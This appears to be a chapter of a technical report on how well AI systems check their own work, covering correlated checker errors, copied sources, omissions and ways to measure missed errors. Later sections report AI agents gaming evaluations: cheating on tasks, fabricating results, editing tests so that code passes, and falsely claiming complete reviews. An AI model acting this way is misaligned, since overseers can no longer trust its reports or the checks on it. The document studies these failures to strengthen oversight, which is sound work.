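Self-verification helps most when the check requires something the generator did not already have to get right. Jin and colleagues tested a simple case, asking whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or the upper or lower half. With only the image, five models correctly judged a proposed answer in 48% of cases. When the prompt for a left-or-right question also gave the region's horizontal position, they were correct in 57% of cases. When it gave the vertical position instead, which was accurate but irrelevant, they were correct in 44%. The improvement therefore came from specific evidence rather than from additional information of any kind. But 57% is a poor result for a checker given the deciding fact, and suggests that models this small can't always use the evidence they get.

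The model must also be reasonably good at the task. Zhou and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems of medium difficulty, a model's checking accuracy rose steadily with its ability to solve the problems. On hard problems, checking accuracy levelled off at about 65%, no matter how strong the checker was. Very easy problems produced few errors to catch. Self-checking therefore works best on tasks that a model often gets right but sometimes gets wrong.

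More time to think also helps if the model uses it for one careful check. In *Hard2Verify*, raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high lifted its score for judging steps from 61 to 75. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of right steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it rejected, so a model that approves everything scores zero. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts was hardly better than a single quick verdict. Quick verdicts from one model tend to miss the same errors, which is also why it's worth considering a different model as the checker.

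Phalod's results support using a self-check to decide which answers to hold back, at least where the check ranks answers better than the probabilities the model already produces. Having the model revise its answers based on the check's verdict is riskier, because errors the check approves stay in place, and the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one if the check rejects it.

The clinic system could apply most of this by changing one instruction. In a fresh context that leaves out the sentence "every clinic improved", it could ask the model to list each clinic's wait for both years and name any clinic where the wait rose. The model would then have to produce clinic C's waits of 60 and 74, which ordinary code can compare. If the system instead asks the model that wrote the sentence whether it is correct, the model is likely to answer yes.

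## What agreement between several checkers shows

A second checker is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two models check the clinic summary, and each accepts 20% of wrong claims. If they miss errors independently, both accept only 4% of wrong claims. If they always miss the same errors, the figure stays at 20%.

### The chance that both checkers miss an error

The *error correlation* of two checkers is the degree to which they go wrong on the same cases. Let $p$ be each checker's miss rate (its false acceptance rate), and give each checker a variable that is 1 when it misses an error and 0 when it catches one. Each variable has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. Their correlation $r$ is their covariance divided by that variance:

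$$r = \frac{P(\text{both miss}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

The table below uses $p = 20\%$. Its last column assumes that half of all claims are correct and that neither checker rejects a correct one. Under those assumptions, when a single checker accepts a claim, the claim is correct 83% of the time.

| Error correlation | Both miss an error | Second misses an error that the first missed | Claim is right if both accept it |
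|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 89% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 83% |

With three checkers, the correlations between pairs are no longer enough to determine the chance that all three miss an error. If each misses 20% of errors and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, that chance can be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

### How many independent checks a group is worth

For $k$ checkers with the same miss rate and the same correlation between every pair, the average of their variables has variance

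$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\,\bigl(1 + (k-1)r\bigr).$$

The average of $n$ independent checkers has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent checks:

$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

As $k$ grows, $n$ approaches $1/r$. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand checkers are worth fewer than two independent ones.

In September 2026, Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, applied this formula to the automatic marking of mathematics answers. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered each of 24,998 problems eight times, and programs with fixed rules compared the answers with the answer key. The correlation was 0.530, so the eight samples counted as

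$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.530} = 1.70.$$

Xin measured how strongly one checker's errors were correlated across eight answers from the same model to the same problem. The correlation was about zero for answers with a unit of measurement and 0.69 for answers with a square root. A checker that doesn't treat $\sqrt{8}$ and $2\sqrt{2}$ as equal, for example, will wrongly reject every answer written in the unexpected form. Adding more checkers would not make the eight answers less alike.

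The 0.530 also mixes easy problems with hard ones, which can produce a correlation even if the errors on any one problem are independent. The calculation uses no human labels, and the paper does not specify how a verdict is classified as an error. A 2026 study by Guneet Kohli, which Xin cites, is a better guide for a panel of checkers. In that study, nine model judges provided about as much information as two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

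Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts from the same judge model also has limited benefit. Peng and colleagues found that most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes, because more votes don't correct errors that the model makes every time.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Engineers tried to build independent checks into software long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams separately write programs to the same specification, and a system runs them all and uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much.

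*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

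Every version of the program was right on more than 99% of the cases, and six never failed. But more than one version failed on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight versions failed.

When failures are rare, even a modest correlation between two programs' errors can make joint failures much more common. In one pair, a version from Virginia failed 2,297 times and a version from California failed 936 times. Independent programs with these rates would fail together about twice in a million cases, but these two did so 325 times. Their error correlation was only about 0.22. When $p$ is small, even a small $r$ makes the second term of the formula far larger than the first, because $p^2$ is tiny.

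Four versions shared the mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. At least two versions overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson later found that different mistakes, in unrelated parts of the programs, could also cause failures on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, and using separate teams doesn't change that.

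Voting still helped, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, published about 1990, reports an average failure rate of 700 per million for a single version and 40 per million for a vote among three. Independence would have predicted roughly one per million for the vote.

The reply answers Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and three of his former students. As Knight and Leveson quote them, the critics argued that the programs were written by students in a class, without a rigorous development process, and so were weak evidence about N-version programming done properly. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 mistakes removed before acceptance was identical.

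Knight and Leveson reply that the UCLA study counted identical mistakes in the code but never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. They also say its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The strongest answer to the complaint about method is data from a later experiment. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

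Years later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the benefit of N-version programming debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, and Lyu had been one of the critics. Experiments can't settle the question for the most critical systems. American aviation rules in practice allow such systems at most one failure in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at that level.

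### Shared errors among language models

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply the cost, but language models have made extra versions cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again. Extra checkers are just as cheap, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes.

In June 2026, Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped on average by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs.

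That overlap is low, but probably higher than it would be if the judges' errors were independent. The paper does not define overlap. If it means the number of errors both judges made divided by the number at least one made, independent judges with these models' error rates (about 7% and 13%, based on their balanced accuracy) would have overlaps of about 4% and 7%, respectively. The measured overlaps would then imply error correlations between 0.2 and 0.25.

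The judges also err in opposite directions, which lowers the overlap. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 was strict and the other two were more permissive. A false rejection and a false acceptance can't happen on the same answer, because one needs a right answer and the other a wrong one. The overlap in missed errors between two permissive judges may therefore be higher than the overall figure.

Earlier work seems to contradict this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on one set of results and 60% on another, at least about double the baselines. More accurate models agreed more often. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so using models from different companies does not guarantee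 independent checks.

The two results differ mainly because they measure different things. The 2025 figures leave out every question that only one model got wrong, while the 2026 figures depend on those cases. Suppose two models each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong, and five of those questions are the same. Their overlap is five of the 35 questions that at least one got wrong, or 14%. If they chose the same wrong option on three of the shared five, their agreement when both are wrong is 60%. With yes-or-no verdicts, as in the 2026 test, that agreement is always 100%, because each case has only one wrong verdict. The tasks also differ, since the 2025 models answered questions and the 2026 judges checked finished work.

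A majority vote is less reliable when models choose the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. The paper attributes this to correlated errors. Giving every model an equal vote probably also lowered the score, because it lets weaker models outvote the best one.

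In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000, and on some of them every model chose the same wrong answer. The answer key may be wrong for a few of these questions.

Errors in forecasts are even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is probably unavoidable, since an event nobody could foresee pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

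### Disagreement as a warning

Even if agreement is weak evidence, disagreement can help a system decide which answers to send to a person. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read a question together with the first model's answer. The second model doesn't write anything. A program records the probability it assigns to each token of the answer and calculates a surprise score,

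$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, given the question and the earlier tokens. In their example, Llama-3-8B confidently answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B assigns that year a low probability, which flags the answer as doubtful. (The right year is 1941.)

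The test used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the surprise score ranked a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty did so 59% of the time. Asking the second model outright whether the answer was correct worked about as well as guessing on MMLU. On arithmetic word problems, having the second model solve the problem and comparing the answers worked better than the surprise score, at 90% against 62%. However, writing a full solution takes more computing.

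On MMLU, second models of similar size from different families did as well as much more capable ones. On trivia questions, a stronger second model did help, presumably because it knew facts that the first one lacked. The check failed when both models lacked the same facts. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's trivia answers, the check scored 42%, worse than guessing, while a check based on Mistral's own uncertainty scored 85%.

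### Writing one requirement in two languages

A developer can also try to make one model's mistakes less alike by changing the form it works in. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to formal specifications, which can state the wrong requirement precisely.

One of their tasks asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 specifications that a model wrote, eight had the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position exists. Only five were right, so a vote for the most common version picked the wrong one.

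The model first writes ten draft specifications. A program cuts them into fragments and builds two small formal languages from them. Both languages can express every draft, but the program cuts the drafts differently for each, so swapping symbols is not enough to translate a draft from one language to the other. The model then writes ten specifications in each language. The system accepts a specification only if a solver, a program that reasons about formulas, proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

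Dai and colleagues measured how often two wrong specifications were wrong in the same way. On HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, the share fell from 25.2% when both specifications were in the same language to 21.9% when they were in different languages. On the harder LiveCodeBench, it fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Most of the overlap on the easier tasks remained, perhaps because the specifications in both languages come from the same drafts.

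The specifications the system accepted were still correct more often than those accepted by voting. With GPT-5.4 mini on LiveCodeBench, 50% of them passed the tests for correctness, compared with 28% under voting. This is partly because the system accepted fewer. Across all the models, it accepted a specification for 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting did so for 73% and 49%. Voting must often have been wrong, since the initial drafts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the tasks.

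Disagreement between the languages can also expose an unclear requirement, which only the person who set the task can clarify. One task is to check whether any rotation of a second word occurs in the first, but its description doesn't cover an empty second word. All ten specifications in one language required the answer "true" for that case, while eight of ten in the other required "false".

### Consistency between answers

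Some checks test only whether a model's answers are logically consistent with each other, so they need neither a source nor a second model. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed such checks in 2023 for questions whose right answers nobody can supply, such as forecasts, which a user could otherwise check only by waiting for the event.

If a model puts the chance that the clinics' mean wait will fall next year at 70%, and the chance that it will not fall at 50%, at least one forecast is wrong, because the two must add up to 100%. A model that bet on these forecasts would pay \$0.70 for a ticket worth \$1 if the wait falls, and \$0.50 for a ticket worth \$1 if it does not. A trader could sell it both tickets for \$1.20 and would have to pay out only \$1, whatever happened to the waits.

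*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses this idea to measure how inconsistent two forecasts are. Let $a$ be the forecast for an event and $b$ the forecast for its opposite. The trader replaces them with $q$ and $1 - q$, choosing $q$ so that the profit, under a logarithmic scoring rule, is the same whether or not the event happens. That profit is the size of the violation:

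$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

The violation $V$ is zero when $a + b = 1$. For forecasts of 70% and 50%, the trader's $q$ is about 60% and $V$ is 0.043. Forecasts of 99% and 21% also add up to 120%, but their violation is 0.145 because the logarithmic rule penalises errors more heavily near certainty. Similar checks require that the forecast stay the same when someone rewords the question, or that a fall of more than five days never be rated more likely than a fall of any size.

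Passing such a check proves much less than failing it. Suppose a system reads the first version of the clinic table and states that this year's mean wait is 44 days, that it fell by 6 days, that it fell by 12%, and that clinic C's wait fell by 10 days. These statements are consistent, since 50 − 6 = 44 and 6 is 12% of 50, but all four are false because clinic C's figure should have been 74.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

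Once a first checker has accepted a claim, acceptance by a second one multiplies the odds that the claim is right by

$$\frac{P(\text{second accepts} \mid \text{first accepted, claim right})}{P(\text{second accepts} \mid \text{first accepted, claim wrong})}.$$

Agreement makes a claim more likely to be true only if this ratio is above 1. In the table at the start of the section, it is 5 for independent checkers, 1.67 at a correlation of 0.5, and 1 for checkers that miss the same errors. Even an independent second checker adds almost nothing if it accepts 95% of right claims and 90% of wrong ones, because its ratio is only 1.06.

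The ratio also depends on what information the checkers have. A second model that reads the first version of the clinic table can confirm the first model's sums, but not that clinic C's figure is correct. The inspector who timed the waits at clinic A could have found a number different from the table's, so her agreement is evidence about the actual waits.

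## Errors that a check against the source cannot find

Before clinic C's correction, a checker that read only the table could not have determined whether the entry of 50 days was correct or patients had waited 74 days.

In general, let $S(w)$ be the source that exists when the facts are $w$. If $S(w_1) = S(w_2)$, and a claim is true under $w_1$ but false under $w_2$, a check that uses only the source accepts the claim with the same probability in both cases. Over pairs of cases like this,

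$$\text{false acceptance rate} = 1 - \text{false rejection rate},$$

which is a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. Improving the checker doesn't change this, because it lacks the information that would separate the two cases.

### Wrong sources and copied ones

*AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) distinguishes input integrity (the quality of the data entering a system) from processing integrity (whether the system transforms that data correctly). It gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of bad input. In 2018, faulty sensor data caused the automated flight control to push an aircraft's nose down repeatedly, which led to a fatal crash. Checking the software's response against the sensor reading would not have revealed the fault, because the reading was wrong.

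Digital signatures and content hashes don't catch this error either. They can prove that a figure came from clinic C and that nobody altered it on the way, but clinic C itself sent the wrong figure of 50. Reviews that included trials before journals retracted them had the same weakness, since every number in them may have matched the published trials.

A wrong figure looks more convincing when it appears in several places. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a report of it is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 75%. Three independent reports raise it to 96%, because the odds become 27 to 1, but three copies of one report should raise it only to 75%.

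*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether language models distinguish copies of a report from independent confirmation, using false reports about invented people. The models could answer "true", "false" or "unsure". Phi-4 accepted 33% of the false claims when it saw one report and 96% when it saw three identical copies. Gemini Pro accepted 11% with one report, 59% with three identical copies and 100% with three differently worded reports.

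Gemini Pro answered "unsure" every time it was given a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. When it had to choose between "true" and "false", the same note with three copies of the story made it answer "false" for 90% of the claims. This is an overcorrection, because copying a report is not evidence against it. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note must also have made Gemini Pro reject many true claims.

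The experimenters supplied the note, but a real system has to work out where its sources got their information. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) treats reposts, paraphrases and repeated queries to one dataset as sharing an "evidence root" and counts them once. Two reporters who each gather facts about the same event count separately. By this rule, a press release and a newspaper article that both take clinic C's figure of 50 days from the table add no evidence beyond the table. However, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) notes that telling a model to count shared evidence once can also make it give less weight to evidence that is not a copy.

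### Evidence that nobody retrieved

A source may be accurate but incomplete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. The archive held 4,772 matching documents for 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20 and introduced them with "Found 20 document(s)". Another tool reported that it had searched the full text of a document when it had stopped after a million characters.

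To test how this affects checkers, Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on such misleading output. One was that the archive has exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three models checked each answer against the tool's output and accepted it in all 90 checks. When the output stated its limits, they rejected the answers in all 90. The models had compared the text correctly both times.

They also needed the right question. In a further test with 46 false answers that agents had actually written, the researcher varied both the question and the evidence:

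| Question to the checker | Accepted, tool output only | Accepted, with the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

A checker that looks only for support can miss a fact that contradicts the answer if the tool's output doesn't include it. These answers all came from one archive, but many search tools limit how many results they return, so a system should store the total number of matches along with the ones it read.

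### The omission experiment

Even when the missing information is available, people and models often fail to notice that something is missing. Park, Deng and colleagues measured this in *Critical or Compliant?*, first published in November 2025. They had a model write step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable in 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture and a short description. Each situation appeared once with the right verdict and once with the wrong one, according to an existing dataset. Each of 800 people saw one of the resulting 800 items.

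Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers planted one flaw by removing an essential step (an omission), making one step conflict with another (a contradiction), or adding an invented detail (a hallucination). Participants and six models then judged whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Planted flaw | People who noticed it | Range for the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 30% to 68% |
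| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70% to 94% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 50% to 88% |

Since 15.5% of people reported an error even in sound reasoning, some of the 39.4% probably didn't notice the omission. Participants also seem to have judged the verdict along with the reasoning. When the reasoning was sound, 4% reported an error if the verdict was right and 27% if it was wrong.

Repeating the check with a model helped little. When the model checked 50 items per flaw five times each, it caught the contradictions every time but missed 58% of the omissions in all five attempts. Changing the instructions helped more. A prompt that listed the types of error raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79%, with false alarms unchanged at 20%. Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%.

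Some participants may have thought a missing step too obvious to mention, which would make omissions look harder to detect than they are. People can also disagree more about moral judgments than about a table of waiting times. Still, readers can't find an omission by comparing two statements on the page, as they can with a contradiction. If the clinic system reported only that waits fell by 4 days at clinics A and B and by 6 at clinic D, every claim would pass a check against the source, and a reader might not notice that clinic C was missing.

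### Misread questions

A generator and its checker can both compute the wrong quantity. Suppose the health authority asks whether the average patient waited less this year. Clinic D treats 700 of the 1,000 patients, and the other three clinics treat 100 each. In the corrected table, the unweighted mean wait across the four clinics is 50 days in both years, but the mean weighted by patients fell from 50 days to 46.4. If the generator and the checker both use the unweighted mean, every recomputation will confirm the wrong answer, that waits did not change.

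*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) reports this kind of error in programs for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. AI agents wrote and tested the programs before submitting them. In 71 of 249 failed submissions, the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the program. For instance, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the results its tests expected. The program passed those tests but failed four of five independent ones.

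The researchers then had a second agent do the testing, and it read the task but not the first agent's code or reasoning. With GPT-6 Astra writing and Claude Fable 5.1 testing, the estimated chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8%. Working alone, Astra reached 68.8% and Fable 79.4%. Part of the gain may have come from running and revising the code, which the models working alone couldn't do. Across this pairing and the reverse, the testers still approved 16 wrong programs out of 170.

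A second reader also can't recover a requirement missing from the task description. The person who asked can supply it if the system restates the question before answering, for example as "You want the mean of the four clinics, with each clinic counting equally."

### Assumptions that the data do not contain

The first version of the clinic table showed shorter waits after the new booking system started, but this doesn't show that the system shortened them. Waits could also have fallen because there were fewer patients that year.

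Data from clinics without the new system would help. Suppose their mean wait also fell, from 50 days to 44. The estimated effect of the booking system is then

$$(44 - 50) - (44 - 50) = 0.$$

This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the new booking system. That assumption is wrong if, say, the authority chose the clinics where demand was about to fall. Choosing clinics at random makes such a difference between the groups less likely, but it can still occur by chance when there are only a few clinics. The AI system should list the assumption as a separate entry in the dependency record, so that the recommendation to extend the booking system doesn't appear to rest on the table alone.

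### When a reward depends on passing the check

Developers often train models by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. Suppose an honest attempt at a task passes with probability $s$, and a shortcut that leaves the task undone passes with probability $f$. If both take the same effort, the shortcut earns more reward on average whenever $f > s$. Harder tasks have a lower $s$, so even a checker with few false acceptances can reward the shortcut more than the honest attempt. Training also changes which wrong answers reach the checker, so a false acceptance rate measured before training may no longer apply.

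An evaluation by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, shows how much this can distort a measurement. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR detected more cheating, which it defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

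| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same work by the model. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. The lowest also depends on METR detecting the cheating, because any cheating attempt it missed would count as a success. According to Research & Development World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for GPT-5.6.

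An agent can also make a check pass by changing the check. Hamdi and colleagues found that in 30 of the 249 failed submissions, the agent had altered a test or its reading of the result to fit the program's output. A system can prevent some of this by keeping the tests where the generator can't edit them.

### Reports of checks that never took place

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service. They compared each agent's final report with the log of what it had opened. A file counted as touched if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched.

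In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but they had warned their users. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, and simpler file collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't generalise to ordinary work.

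Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. Graders may have rewarded convincing reports because they couldn't see whether the models had done the work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. OpenAI has given the first explanation for similar false claims by an earlier model, o3, and responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete runs.

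A model that cheats on checks more often doesn't always make more false reports. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) classified 50.5% of GPT Sol's assessed runs as gamed, compared with 14.4% of Sonnet's. Yet Sonnet had the most confirmed false claims of completion (55), and Opus had the fewest (17). Some of these claims described work as verified although it had a concrete defect.

A false claim that a check was run is easier to catch than a wrong table, because code can compare the claim with the log of the agent's actions. The list of completed checks should therefore come from the log, not from the model's summary.

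### Sutton's principle and the value of a prediction

The computer scientist Richard Sutton (2001) proposed that an AI system can maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself, by testing it against experience. He describes a robot that recognises something as a doorway but can't pass through it. If the system doesn't register this failure, it can't use it to recognise doorways better. A system that can try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded can test its own idea of what counts as a chair.

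The principle is too strict if taken literally, because a system can also use corrections from people, as the clinic system does when clinic C reports its error. But the principle does show what is missing when a system only rereads its table. The table records experience, and the system has no experience of its own to test it against.

New data can provide such a test if the system has made a prediction beforehand. As with a second checker's verdict, a result supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is right than when it is wrong. Rereading clinic C's entry gives 50 whether the real wait is 50 days or 74, so it doesn't change the odds that the wait is 50 days. Suppose instead that on 1 October the system predicts that patients who book that day will be seen within a week of 20 November. If the real wait is 74 days, they would be seen around 14 December, outside that range.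 If the prediction has a 90% chance of coming true when the wait is 50 days and a 5% chance when it is 74, success multiplies the odds that the wait is 50 days by 18, and failure divides them by about 9.5.

The system has to store the prediction, with its date and margin, before the result arrives. Otherwise a language model can probably find an explanation that fits any result. The system also has to count failed predictions, since a few out of many will come true by chance. The result should come from the appointments themselves. If it comes from clinic C's next report, and the clinic repeats its mistake there, the prediction will appear to succeed.

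A successful prediction also can't show which of two explanations is right if both predict the same thing. For example, a better booking system and a lasting drop in demand would both keep waits short next year. Only the booking system explanation predicts that waits will fall more at clinics randomly chosen to adopt the system than at the others, so testing that prediction would distinguish the two.

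Only the outcome can settle some doubts about a planned action. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), a model lists reasons why an action might be wrong and looks for evidence on each. It marks a doubt as "deferred" if the answer depends on the action's effect, and deferred doubts don't block the action. That is reasonable when the action is easy to reverse. For the booking system, such doubts are a reason to try a few more clinics before extending it everywhere.

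### Other tests from outside

A known total can show that there is an error without showing where it is. Suppose the authority's appointment records give a mean wait of 50 days for the four clinics, while the first version of the table gives 44. The waits in the table add up to 176 days instead of 200, and the missing 24 days are clinic C's error. If another clinic's figure had been 24 days too high, the totals would have matched despite both errors.

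| Outside test | Error it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separately collected data | a wrong figure, including one that several pages copied | a fault in both collections |
| Known total | missing records, or a wrong figure | errors that cancel out |
| Prediction made beforehand | a wrong figure or a false assumption | a rival explanation with the same prediction |
| Outcomes at clinics with and without the system | a false claim about the cause | other differences between the clinics |
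| Asking the person who posed the question | a misread question | a need that the person doesn't mention |

AI systems that do research seldom include such tests. Of the nine closed-loop systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, only one had an outside test in its loop, and it predates agents built on language models.

Outside tests can also be wrong. Ding and colleagues describe A-Lab, a robotic laboratory reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how it had identified what it made. The experiments were physical, but the system still had to interpret the measurements, and a wrong interpretation can make a failed experiment look like a success.

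## Measuring how many errors a self-checking system catches

The false acceptance rates in the experiments so far range from almost zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the task and the kind of error. The developer of a new system therefore has to measure its rate on the system's own output.

### A test in three parts

In the first part, people label a random sample of claims that the system made in ordinary use. The sample has to include claims that the checker accepted, because any errors it missed are among them. The labellers shouldn't see the checker's verdicts, and they need a fixed version of the source. Peng and colleagues found that nobody can label a demand for the "most up-to-date" information unless it comes with a date or a saved copy of the source. After they removed such cases, their two groups of labellers agreed on only 90.4% of the rest. The work took about 500 hours,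 or 12 minutes per case.

A random sample may contain few errors. If 2% of claims are wrong, labelling 1,000 of them yields about 20 errors. A checker that accepts four of those 20 could have an underlying false acceptance rate from 8% to 42%, at 95% confidence. If it accepts 20 of 100 errors, the range narrows to 13% to 29%.

The second part makes up for this by planting known errors of every type in the output. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) did this with three altered copies of each of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. Nearly every copy had one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind, such as a method that doesn't match the results. Across the three copies, each type appeared in one subtle, one clear and one blatant form. A subtle numerical error changed the second decimal of a figure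 in the abstract, and a blatant one made percentages add up to more than 100.

Twelve AI reviewers read the altered papers. The table gives the share of planted errors that four of them caught in astrophysics, so the false acceptance rate is 100% minus that share.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
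| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Code caught almost the same number of errors in total, but Claude Code, which can run programs, caught more numerical errors and fewer general ones. Skepthical, which the researchers built, led on citations because it retrieves and reads the cited papers. It had no such lead in machine learning, so a rate measured in one field may not hold in another.

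The reviewers also read an unaltered copy of each paper, which shows how often they raise false alarms. A published paper can contain real mistakes, so Zubeldia and colleagues had models and programs decide whether each complaint about the unaltered copy was justified. Most reviewers had false alarm rates below 10%, and complaints about mathematics were the main source of false alarms.

The third part introduces deliberate changes to the source, only some of which affect the system's conclusions. From the first version of the clinic table, the system concluded that (1) the mean wait fell 12%, (2) every clinic improved, (3) clinic D's wait fell by 6 days and (4) the authority should extend the booking system. Conclusion 4 depends on 1 and 2.

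| Planted change | Conclusions that lose their support |
|---|---|
| Clinic C's wait becomes 74 days instead of 50 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| Only a fall of at least 5 days now counts as an improvement | 2 and 4 |
| A fifth clinic joins the table, where waits rose from 30 days to 35 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| Clinic A's wait becomes 38 days and clinic B's becomes 44 | none |
| Someone puts the rows in a different order | none |

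Checking each of four conclusions against each of five changes takes 20 decisions. The system should withdraw the conclusion in eight cases and keep it in the other twelve. The developer reports how many of the eight cases the system got wrong by keeping the conclusion, and how many of the twelve it got wrong by withdrawing it. Some changes should reach the system indirectly, like clinic C's email about bookings in mid-December, because models often miss indirect changes.

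### Why planted errors may be easier to catch

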